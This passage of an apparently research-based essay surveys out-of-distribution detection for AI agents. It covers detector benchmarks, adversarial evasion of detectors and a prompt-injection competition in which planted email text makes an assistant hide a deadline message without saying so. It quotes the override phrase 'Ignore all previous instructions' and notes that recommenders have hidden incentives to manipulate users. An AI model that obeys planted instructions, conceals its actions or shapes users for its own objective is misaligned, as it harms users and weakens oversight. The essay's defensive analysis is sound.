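Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learner first copies the expert's demonstrations. Then it acts on its own, and the expert gives the right action for every situation it reaches. The researchers add these examples to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat the process. For a driving system, the data come to include positions near the edge of the road and the actions that return the car to the center. In tests on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than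 earlier methods.

The improvement in the guarantee depends on a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a learner with error rate ε in the situations that it reaches itself,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the excess is at most 0.1. DAgger's own guarantee adds a constant that doesn't grow with T. A steering error on a wide road has a small u, because the expert can soon correct it. When one action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound goes back to T²ε. Deleting a live database with no undo has a u close to T.

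With DAgger, the learner also doesn't have to recognize the roadside as unfamiliar, because it has now trained there. This works only for situations the learner reached in training while an expert was available to label them.

Newer theory suggests that errors need not compound as badly as the first bound allows. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes learners that only copy demonstrations, trained with a loss based on the logarithm of the probability they give to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner uses one rule throughout the task, the gap between the learner's total performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to T for a given number of demonstrations. The first bound still holds for any fixed ε, but longer demonstrations contain more to learn from, so in effect ε falls as T rises.

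Their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game agreed with the theory: the learner's shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow with the length of the task. A simplified experiment with language generation, in which each word a model writes becomes part of its next input, gave broadly similar but less clear-cut results. The theory assumes that the learner can represent the expert's rule, and growth with T² can be unavoidable when the expert acts partly at random. Compounding errors are therefore a real risk for agents, but not an inevitable result of long tasks.

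### Shift by accident, by design and by incentive

The driving program changes its inputs by accident. A system can also change what it is trying to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences its own target. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

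They write D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss ℓ on that distribution:

PR(θ) = E over Z from D(θ) of ℓ(Z; θ)

An ordinary test uses the same data for every model. In this formula, changing the model also changes the data.

The paper's toy example of a biased coin can be adapted to loans. Suppose that 70% of a group of risky borrowers would default if the bank's model predicted a 50% default rate, and that every ten points added to the prediction raise the actual rate by two points. The first model predicts 70%, and 74% default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. Further retraining converges on 75%, where the prediction matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that retraining reaches a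 stable point when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

A novelty detector checking loan applications would find nothing unusual at any stage, because the applicants are the same kind of people as before. Only the relationship between applicant and outcome has changed, which *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) calls outcome performativity.

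Sometimes a system is meant to cause change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting that a patient will develop a medical condition so that doctors can prevent it. If they succeed, the prediction turns out to be wrong. Most of what an agent does is also meant to change its environment. A coding agent is supposed to change the code, so a detector that flagged every change the agent caused would constantly raise alarms during normal work.

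A system may also benefit from the shift. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any shift that an algorithm's own predictions or behavior cause. For example, a content recommender can improve its results by learning what its users like, which is what its designers want, or by changing which users it has and what they like. The incentive to change users may stay "hidden", meaning that the system doesn't act on it, but Krueger and colleagues warn that a change to the learning algorithm or the training procedure could cause the system to act on it.

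The loan example shows how such an incentive can arise from a harmless-looking objective. If a model minimized its performative risk, it would predict a default rate of 83.3% for the risky group, and 76.7% would default. That prediction is further from the actual rate than the stable model's 75%. Yet the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because the prediction pushes more people into default and a more one-sided outcome is easier to predict. A monitor that looked for unusually large prediction errors would miss this shift, since the errors get smaller.

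### When every observation looks ordinary

If the sensors on a simulated moon lander begin to report its state from several steps earlier, each report still gives a position, speed and tilt that are normal for a descent. A detector that scores observations one at a time therefore has nothing to flag. Detecting the fault requires comparing successive reports with the engine commands. For instance, the main engine may fire, but the next report shows the craft still speeding up.

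*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) includes this fault in a benchmark for detectors. The fault changes p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the current state s and the action a. Better features of a single observation would therefore not help detect it, which makes this limit different in kind from the other limits of single-image scores.

One of their detectors, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), targets that relationship. Several networks learn from normal flights to predict the next state from the current state and the action. At each step the detector samples a number of predictions and takes the smallest squared distance between any of them and what happened:

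z = min ‖s′ − ŝ′‖²

This also helps with changes the agent makes on purpose. An action can transform the scene completely and still get a low score if the networks predicted the result.

A detector that looks only one step ahead can miss some changes. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) added random noise to a simulated signal. At a random moment, they made each noise value depend on the one before, while keeping the overall strength of the noise the same. They compare such faults to a smudge on a camera lens, which causes a run of related errors instead of scattered ones. PEDM had an AUROC of 51%, no better than guessing, and raised no alarm within the 200 steps of an episode. Their own detector, DEXTER, computes statistics over the last ten observations, including how closely each value follows earlier ones.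 It had an AUROC of 89% and raised an alarm after about 20 steps.

DEXTER's longer view can make it slower and less accurate. When Nasvytis and colleagues severely disturbed the actions of a controller balancing a pole on a cart, PEDM scored 98% and reacted in under two steps, while DEXTER scored 55% and took 69 steps. An operator who installs only one of these detectors has to guess what kind of change will occur. Novelty scores for images have the same problem.

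### Detection tests with reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers have mostly studied detection in agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021), an early example, altered quantities such as gravity in simple simulations. Even the highest AUROC among the many altered versions of each simulation was only 72.7% for a pendulum, compared with 99.3% for a pole on a cart.

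Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, tested four detectors on faulty sensors and on changes in the physics, such as wind or a weaker engine, in seven simulations. The AUROC, averaged over the detectors, was between 92% and 96% for sensor faults and between 77% and 83% for changes in physics. The changes that were harder to detect also did more damage. Sensor faults lowered the lunar lander's average reward from 213.5 to between 124 and 186, while changes in physics lowered it to between 81 and 118. The detectors raised false alarms on roughly a tenth of normal steps, which is too often for practical use, and Danesh and Fern call for reducing that rate by orders of magnitude.

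In their 2026 benchmark, Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights of one well-trained lunar lander, then tested them on 20 flights for each of nine changes. A flight lasts up to 500 steps and the change begins at step 166, which leaves at most 334 steps to detect it. Some detectors' scores rise late even in normal flights, so the benchmark compares each altered flight with an unaltered one at the same step. This comparison lowered one detector's average AUROC from 90.1% to 53.9%.

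For each change, the table gives the detector with the highest AUROC and the average number of steps before it raised an alarm. The last column gives the shortest average delay of any detector, with that detector's AUROC in parentheses.

| Change | Best AUROC | Delay of that detector | Shortest delay of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the sensors | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 (99.9%) |
| Sensor readings dropping to zero | 99.8% | 0.9 | 0.9 (99.8%) |
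| Sensor readings shuffled in time | 99.9% | 0.0 | 0.0 (99.9%) |
| Sudden jump in all readings | 99.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 (98.1%) |
| Observations arriving late | 69.7% | 322.8 | 72.6 (53.3%) |
| Engine command stuck | 91.9% | 45.3 | 32.1 (88.9%) |
| All movements exaggerated | 92.7% | 297.3 | 26.9 (89.9%) |
| Movements exaggerated only when the main engine fires | 63.6% | 334.0 | 145.9 (47.0%) |
| Movements exaggerated gradually | 86.9% | 326.1 | 81.3 (79.9%) |

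The detectors caught changes to the readings themselves almost perfectly and almost at once, but did much worse when the change was in timing or in how the craft responded to its engines. When only the main engine's effect had changed, the best detector had a delay of 334, which means it never raised an alarm in any of the 20 flights. The fastest detector for that change had an AUROC below 50%, so its earlier alarms don't show that it recognized the problem.

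Some of the long delays come from a high alarm threshold. PEDM, the best detector in the four rows with delays near 300 or more, raises an alarm only when its score exceeds the highest value it produced on a separate set of normal data. A lower threshold would give earlier warnings and might work well for exaggerated movements, but it wouldn't work for the two hardest cases. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the altered steps would also flag 84.6% of normal steps in the test with late observations and 87.6% in the test with the main engine.

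The size of the change also affects detection. When Mittag and colleagues exaggerated all movements by 15%, PEDM's AUROC was 60.8%. It reached 92.7% only when they more than doubled the movements.

The benchmark covers a single simulation and a single trained agent, and only part of it includes the feedback loop. For the first five changes in the table, Mittag and colleagues edited recordings of normal flights, so the lander never reacted to the fault. They applied the other four, including the stuck engine, during flight. The best detector for the stuck engine used no information about engines and measured only how unusual the craft's position and motion were. It worked because the fault had carried the lander into unusual states, about 45 steps after the trouble began. An agent's errors can therefore make a problem easier to detect, but only after those errors have had some effect.

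### Whether a robot's alarm comes in time

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) measured in *Can you trust your Agent?* whether alarms come early enough to prevent an accident. Their simulated robot arm picks up a box and moves it to a target, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 normal attempts. They then made the box bigger, made it 20 times heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the edge of the table or set it moving. The arm began to drop objects, and with the moving box, 68 of 100 attempts ended in a fall that the researchers counted as dangerous.

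Haider and colleagues' three detectors did well by the usual measure, each with an average AUROC of about 90% at telling changed conditions from normal ones. The researchers then replayed every attempt that ended in a dangerous fall to find the last moment at which freezing the arm would have prevented it. Depending on the change, that moment came an average of 10 to 20 steps before the fall. When only alarms raised by then counted as successes, the detectors' average success rates were 52%, 55% and 65%. For the heavy box, they were 10%, 13% and 43%.

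The detectors also raised alarms in 81% to 85% of the cases where there was no accident to prevent. Many of these alarms would have been correct in an image test, because the conditions had changed, but the robot still delivered the heavy box in 82 of 100 attempts. A detector that stops the arm whenever something is new would prevent some falls, but it would also stop a great deal of work that the arm could have finished safely. Both evaluations used the same recordings and detectors, so a detector can have an AUROC of 90% and still do poorly at giving timely and useful warnings.

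### How much pretraining might help

These results support part of the inference from images to agents. The same methods work when a change shows in individual observations. The Mahalanobis distance, the score behind the best image results of 2021, had an AUROC of 98.1% for the sudden jump in the lander's readings. But none of the detectors in these experiments used broadly pretrained features, the main source of the gains on images. They learned from recordings of a single task, often from a few dozen numbers per step or fewer. The experiments show how hard the problem is without broad pretraining and leave open how much it would help.

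There is some reason to expect it to add a lot. An agent built on a language model usually receives a record of its earlier steps with each new input, so it isn't limited to one observation at a time. Its pretraining text also includes many commands followed by their results. Predicting that text teaches the model what normally follows an action, which is roughly what PEDM's networks learn about the lander. A server's reply could then stand out as surprising even if it would be ordinary in another context.

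However, the record also contains the agent's own mistakes. An agent that has assumed it is working in a staging environment may interpret later messages based on that assumption, and its notes then make the situation look more familiar than it is. A careful expert's demonstrations would include few such records, just as an expert driver's demonstrations include few views from the edge of the road.

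Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, offer some rough evidence from language models. Their agents had to collect keys and leave through a door on a grid. The agents could see only a small area, while hazards spread and the rules of movement changed every 25 steps. The four strongest models, from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families, succeeded in 22% to 50% of games, depending on the model and grid size. All four did worse on the largest grid than on the smallest. That fits with errors building up over longer games, although larger grids are also harder to search. Newer models would probably do better.

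The game measures how well agents adapt to shifts, not whether they detect them, and some of the shifts were stated explicitly in its log. Even so, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that some agents committed too early to a theory of how the game worked and failed to revise it after conditions changed.

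## Inputs chosen to look familiar

The fourth premise of the inference from images to agents is that nobody chooses situations because a detector will miss them. That was true when researchers jammed a simulated lander's engine or set a robot's box moving. But an agent that reads email can receive messages from anyone, including senders who would profit if the agent treated theirs as routine, so the premise is false for that agent.

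### Average and worst cases

Suppose a detector gives each input a novelty score from 0 to 100 and flags every input that scores 1 or more. If the scores of unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over that range, the detector catches 99% of them. But if someone finds an unfamiliar input that scores 0.5 and sends it repeatedly, the detector misses it every time, even though it still catches 99% of random unfamiliar inputs.

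The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold. If each random attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, which the attacker can then repeat. An average score may be good enough for the weak claim, but the strong claim concerns situations where a mistake is permanent, which an attacker may have the most reason to create.

AUROC and FPR95 are both averages over a fixed collection. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, also use a worst-case version of AUROC, in which an attacker may alter each unfamiliar picture slightly before the detector scores it. If S is the novelty score, x a random familiar picture and z a random unfamiliar one, then

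worst-case AUROC = P(min over z′ of S(z′) > S(x))

where z′ can be any picture whose pixels all differ from those of z by at most a small amount ε.

Even this measure is partly an average, because the attacker can make small changes to the picture z but can't replace it. Meinke and colleagues don't allow replacement because a single unfamiliar picture with a low novelty score would then bring the result close to zero. However, someone writing an email to an agent can choose the whole message.

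### Image detectors under attack

Fort, who led the 2021 pretraining study, tested the same kind of detector against altered pictures in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022). The detector used a large pretrained vision transformer, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar collection. Fort altered 128 CIFAR-10 pictures to lower their novelty scores, changing no pixel by more than 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step an ordinary digital picture can record.

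| Novelty score | AUROC, unaltered pictures | AUROC, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP, given the class names | 94.7% | Below 10% |

On three of the four scores, the altered pictures usually ranked as more familiar than genuine CIFAR-100 pictures. The most robust score was the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a picture's distance from the familiar collection as a whole. Averaging it over two networks raised the result under attack to 78.6%.

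Part of the damage occurred because Fort altered the pictures after enlarging them from 32 to 384 pixels a side, which gave the attack 144 times as many pixels to adjust. When Fort altered the original small pictures instead, the Mahalanobis distance still had an AUROC of 93.1%.

Larger changes defeat detectors on small pictures too. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) allowed changes of up to 8/255 on small pictures and 4/255 on large ones, and altered the familiar pictures as well. Over 15 pairs of collections, the average AUROC of the detector that did best on unaltered pictures fell from 93.4% to 1.6%. Their method trains the network to behave like a system that settles into one of two stable states, familiar or unfamiliar, so that small disturbances die out. Its average fell only from 82.0% to 74.0%,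 though it scored 11 points lower than the best detector on unaltered pictures.

The 74.0% is only the lowest score that the attacks they tried produced, and stronger attacks might lower it further. Meinke and colleagues had earlier adapted their attacks to two published defenses and found both much less robust than claimed. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes a more recent defense that scores 25 noisy copies of each picture and combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and changes of up to 8/255, attacks that disguised unfamiliar pictures left seven existing detectors with AUROCs between 3% and 20%. Versions of the new method scored between 51% and 59%, but below 50% when CIFAR-100 was the familiar collection. The attacks targeted the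 underlying score, so an attack designed for the complete detector might lower the AUROCs further.

### The cost of a guarantee

A certified guarantee covers every alteration up to a given size ε, including those no attacker has tried. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, get this guarantee by tracking ranges of values through the network. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a is 0.50 ± 0.01 and b is 0.30 ± 0.01. Its output must lie between 0.67 and 0.73. Repeating this calculation through all the layers gives an upper limit on the classifier's confidence for every picture within ε of the original. Training on example outliers then lowers that limit.

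The experiments used CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one and an ε of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. The AUROC of a detector trained with ordinary outlier exposure fell from 92.4% to 11.0% under attack. One certified version had a guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% and an AUROC of 85.6% on unaltered pictures. A stricter version had a guaranteed AUROC of 54.2%, but only 70.0% on unaltered pictures. The method needs fairly shallow networks because the ranges become too wide to be useful in deep ones. These classifiers were about 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% for a standard deeper network.

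Meinke and colleagues removed nearly all of this loss in accuracy by adding a small certified network to an ordinary classifier. The small network estimates the probability q that a picture is familiar. With K classes, the final probability of class y is

p(y) = q · p(y | familiar) + (1 − q)/K

The ordinary classifier supplies p(y | familiar), which can't exceed 1, so a limit on q also limits the final confidence. With ten classes and a q of at most 20%, for instance, no class can get more than 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28%, even if an attack makes the ordinary classifier certain of a wrong class.

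The combined system was 94.99% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary classifier. When the unfamiliar pictures were house numbers, its AUROC was 98.3% on unaltered pictures, but its guaranteed AUROC was only 53.3%, barely better than guessing. On larger photographs, with animals as the familiar classes, the guaranteed AUROC was 57.5% for flowers and 67.4% for aircraft. Meinke and colleagues found that no method of the time, including theirs, could give a useful guarantee for the error rate at the usual 95% threshold.

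*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) extended certification to any network design without extra training. Its guarantee, like the others, covers only pictures close to the original.

### One detector for several kinds of novelty

*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) tested whether detectors that are good at recognizing new classes also detect other unusual pictures. Its benchmark, BROAD, treats ImageNet's thousand classes as familiar and includes five types of unfamiliar picture: new classes, pictures altered to fool a classifier, computer-generated pictures, corrupted pictures (with blur or snow, for example) and photographs showing two or more familiar classes. The table gives AUROCs for detectors running on a vision transformer.

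| Detector | New classes | Attacks | Generated | Corrupted | Several classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 95.8% | 56.9% | 61.0% | 79.8% | 68.5% | 72.4% |
| Maximum softmax | 90.6% | 58.5% | 64.8% | 78.6% | 71.9% | 72.9% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4% | 74.8% | 69.0% | 83.3% | 63.4% | 77.6% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2% | 85.6% | 72.5% | 95.6% | 26.1% | 73.8% |
| Combination of eight scores | 95.0% | 82.7% | 78.5% | 92.8% | 73.3% | 84.4% |

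ViM detected new classes very well but detected attacks little better than guessing. The combination in the last row did best on average. It learns which values of the eight scores normally occur together on familiar pictures, then flags pictures with unusual sets of values.

A better network didn't always improve the detection of attacks. Replacing a ResNet-50 with the more accurate vision transformer raised the softmax score's AUROC on new classes from 67.3% to 90.6%, but its AUROC on attacks fell from 61.2% to 58.5%. Detection using the Mahalanobis distance over all layers improved on both. A gain on new classes is only weak evidence of a gain on attacks.

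BROAD is also a mild test because its attacks were designed to fool only the classifier. Guille-Escuret and colleagues acknowledge that attacks aimed at a detector typically go undetected.

### Learning when an attacker chooses the test

Real attackers can make visible changes to an image. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) mentions people who get explicit images past filters by laying a large colored rectangle over them. The paper's theory therefore allows test inputs to differ from the training data by any amount and still gives a guarantee.

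The learner starts with n labeled examples from a familiar distribution P and trains an ordinary yes-or-no classifier h. It then receives n test inputs, all at once and without labels, and may abstain on any of them. In the simpler version of the theory, the test inputs come from an arbitrary distribution Q. In the harsher version, an attacker who knows h and the learner's method picks every one. For the simpler version, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with high probability

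(share of P rejected) + (share of Q answered wrongly) ≤ about √(d/n)

The VC dimension, d, measures how rich the set of candidate rules is. With d = 100 and n = 1,000,000 examples, the bound is about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the test inputs came from P, the error would be about d/n, or 0.01%. The slower rate is unavoidable when the distributions differ. Similar bounds hold against the attacker.

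In this method, the learner searches for a second rule that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It abstains wherever the two rules disagree, then searches again. Suppose an attacker finds one input that h gets wrong and sends a thousand copies. A detector that judges each input separately will accept every copy if it accepts the first. But this method's search can't end while that many errors remain, because the true rule agrees with h on the training examples and disagrees with it on all thousand copies.

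This result doesn't contradict the proof by Fang and colleagues that detection is unlearnable in general, because their learner never receives any test inputs. It does depend on strong assumptions:

- The learner can wait for a batch of test inputs before it answers.
- The correct answer for a given input is the same in training and testing.
- The true rule belongs to a set of candidates of limited richness. If even the best candidate is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below roughly √η, which is 10% when η is 1%.

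The guarantee also sets no fixed limit on how many test inputs the learner rejects. If Q doesn't overlap with P at all, the learner may reject every input.

An agent that has to act on one message can't wait for a batch. A company that runs agents for thousands of customers could compare their incoming messages and find the same planted text in many inboxes. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this kind of after-the-fact check, for example reviewing an image filter's decisions once a day. That would be too late to prevent a deletion that can't be undone. It also wouldn't help against a message written for a single target, because one mistake in a large batch is within the error rate that the theorem allows.

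### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in material an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a code file. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried this on 13 models. In one scenario, the target was an assistant checking for urgent emails. The attacker controlled the text of a marketing email and had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply.

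About 3% of the 271,588 attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. Some strategies worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so an attacker could practice on one model and target another.

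The competition favored the attackers, who could read the whole conversation leading up to the planted text. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, and newer models have since surpassed them, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday risk. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's general capability and its resistance to the attacks. Vaze and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong correlation between image classifiers' accuracy and their ability to detect new classes.

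A model might recognize an attack and comply anyway, so compliance doesn't show that it failed to recognize the attack. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) gave models the role of a customer service agent and sent them 300 messages, some of them attacks. In Qwen3-4B, the main model studied, a simple classifier could tell from the early layers' activations whether a message contained an attack. But changing the activations had almost no effect on whether the model complied until the 19th layer. The activations apparently distinguished attacks from ordinary questions well before the layers that determined the model's response. Some of the attacks were blunt, such as "Ignore all previous instructions", so the classifier may have relied partly on telltale wording.

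Models also rarely report tampering on their own initiative. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models notice text inserted into the record of a conversation. When the models simply continued the conversation, they mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6, which was the best at detecting inserted text when asked. A silent model may have noticed the tampering, and could even be concealing that it did, but its operator gets no warning.

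Operators can run a separate detector on incoming material instead. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that planted requests for harmless tasks unrelated to the user's were the hardest to catch. One detector, PIGuard, caught 93% of them, but no other caught more than 39%. Most of the detectors were therefore probably responding to signs of malice, not to whether the text was out of place.

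In the same evaluation, giving the user's request to Sheltron, a small dedicated classifier, raised its AUROC on one test from 86% to 91%. But at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the share of planted instructions it caught fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. An operator who went by AUROC alone would have chosen the worse setup. The classifier's documentation doesn't describe this use, which may explain the drop. Novelty scores helped catch jailbreaks in Feng and colleagues' benchmark, but that result is also an average over a fixed set.

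### Reasoning about motive

A capable agent might recognize manipulation without a novelty score. A person who read a marketing email asking an assistant to hide a message about a contract deadline would wonder why the seller wanted that. The wording may be ordinary, but the request is suspicious because of who is making it and what they stand to gain. Image tests don't measure this kind of reasoning, so the failures of image detectors under attack don't show that agents will lack it.

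Some evidence suggests that general models can do something similar. *Passing the Test You Trained On* told two general-purpose models with seven to eight billion parameters what the user had asked for, then had them judge what the agent's tools returned. At a 1% false alarm rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of planted instructions, depending on the model and the test. One model was trained before one of the tests existed, so it can't have memorized that test's answers. The best dedicated detectors did better, but larger general-purpose models would probably outperform these two.

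None of these experiments directly tests reasoning about motive, and an attacker can supply an innocent motive with the request. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) compares pairs of professional emails that differ in one clause. One email makes an ordinary request, while the other claims authority that the user never gave. Prompt Guard 2, a dedicated classifier, distinguished them with an AUROC of only 59%. A reasoning model might do better, but an honest colleague could have written the same clause, so the email alone may not show whether it is an attack.

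The agent would have to compare the claim with what the user authorized. It can do this for every consequential request, even when nothing seems strange, and an attacker who controls the email can't change the user's instructions. The check is less reliable when those instructions are vague. A user who tells an agent to "deal with my inbox" hasn't said whether it may send a contract to someone who asks for it.

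## Whether agents notice a changed environment and act on it

The fifth premise of the inference from images to agents is that a system that notices novelty acts on it. An agent that notices a conflict between an email and its user's instructions, for example, still has to respond to that conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues found reasoning models that expressed doubt and then gave a definite answer anyway, which is some reason to question the premise.

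Suppose an agent has to save a report in a folder that has become read-only. Five things need to go right:

1. The agent meets evidence of the change. Its save command fails and returns an error.
2. It recognizes the error as a sign that something differs from what it assumed.
3. It diagnoses the cause, which is that the folder is read-only.
4. It revises its plan, for example by saving the report elsewhere.
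5. It stops or asks if no revised plan is clearly acceptable. Someone may have locked the folder on purpose.

A good novelty score would help with recognition and do little for the rest.

### A game agent and a moved coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left end of a level and earns a reward by reaching a coin while avoiding enemies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained only on levels where the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still jumped and dodged well, but they often missed the coin and ran to the wall. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. As with the vase on the coffee robot's counter, training didn't determine which action was right, because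 getting the coin and going to the wall had always led to the same place.

The agent's score can hide the problem, because the coin often lies in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program that chose at random among three ways of moving right got the coin 55.5% of the time, and the standard agent did less than four percentage points better. An agent designed to avoid the failure got it 71.7% of the time.

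*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an agent could ask for help at the right time. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, which chose the action whenever the first agent asked. The researchers compared several rules for when to ask over 1,000 levels, with each rule asking equally often. Five rules used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, including the maximum softmax probability. Two used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector fitted to training observations, with one applying it to the raw screen and the other to the agent's internal features.

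All the rules beat never asking. But the uncertainty rules did clearly worse than asking at random with a fixed probability at every step, and Deep SVDD on the internal features did about as well as random. The uncertain agent rarely asked when it passed the coin, and mostly asked after it had reached the far wall and found no coin.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the altered levels to decide when the agent should ask. The program that received the screen had the agent ask 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal features had it ask 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. Li and colleagues' classifier had the same problem with cats and dogs.

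In a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut summarizes, the mentor took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Deep SVDD and an ensemble again failed to beat a random baseline, which this time decided once, at the start of each level, whether to ask. The best two rules were the maximum softmax probability and asking with a fixed probability at every step. The 2024 study had used the second rule as its random baseline, so its detectors had faced a strong competitor. That rule works like a timer, because an agent that has been on a level for a long time has probably gone wrong and has also had many chances to ask. Plaut points out that this is useful only because running to the wall does no harm. A request triggered this way could come too late for an agent like the PocketOS one, which did its damage with a single command.

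These were small agents that had learned one game from scratch, so the experiments did not test pretrained features. Plaut also suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those in most detection research. Slightly more varied training fixed the behavior itself. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level.

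Robots built on pretrained models have done better at choosing when to ask for help. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a robot controller that learned to estimate its own uncertainty, partly from deliberately corrupted examples. It completed 62.8% of tasks on one model and 68.6% on another, compared with 54.9% and 60.3% when the same number of requests were made at random. A novelty score based on distance in the features of DINO, a pretrained image network, did slightly worse than the learned estimate and needed more help. On the first model it completed 58.5% of tasks while asking at 34.0% of steps, compared with 20.8% of steps for the learned estimate. Pretrained features may therefore help a robot decide when to ask, but here they worked less well than an uncertainty estimate learned for that purpose.

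### How AGNI breaks an agent's assumptions

Language-model agents have a large advantage over the CoinRun agent because they can read error messages and have trained on a great deal of text about broken computers. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what such agents do when their working environment changes. The agents worked in a terminal, typing commands and reading the output. The researchers define environmental novelty as a change that makes an assumption behind a successful strategy false but leaves the task and the grading method the same.

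Their system, AGNI (assumption-guided novelty injection), uses GPT-5.5 to find such assumptions and break them:

- GPT-5.5 attempts a task eight times, and the system keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
- An analyzer reads the attempts and lists what they took for granted that the instructions had not promised. An assumption may concern what the agent will find, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do or how commands behave.
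- A generator proposes small changes that would make one of these assumptions false. The system builds the changed environment and a new reference solution.
- The change survives only if the new solution works, the old one fails and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight fresh attempts. The analyzer also checks that the successful attempts dealt with the change and that no attempt cheated.

Some changes to the environment produce an error message, while others don't. In one task, agents had to start a server and usually did so with the nohup command. AGNI blocked that command, so the attempt returned "Operation not permitted", although starting the server without nohup still worked. In another task, agents had to count the lines in some log files that contained words such as ERROR. AGNI stored the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search returned a count of zero without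 an error. In one run, GPT-5.5 treated the zeros as suspicious and repeated the search, but then reported them anyway. In one run of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the agent inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and got the counts right.

Singh and colleagues gave seven models five attempts at each of 140 ordinary tasks and their changed versions. The last column of the table shows the share of runs on changed tasks in which the agent repeated a failed approach, or a superficial variant of it, at least once.

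| Model | Success, ordinary tasks | Success, changed tasks | Runs with a repeated failed approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
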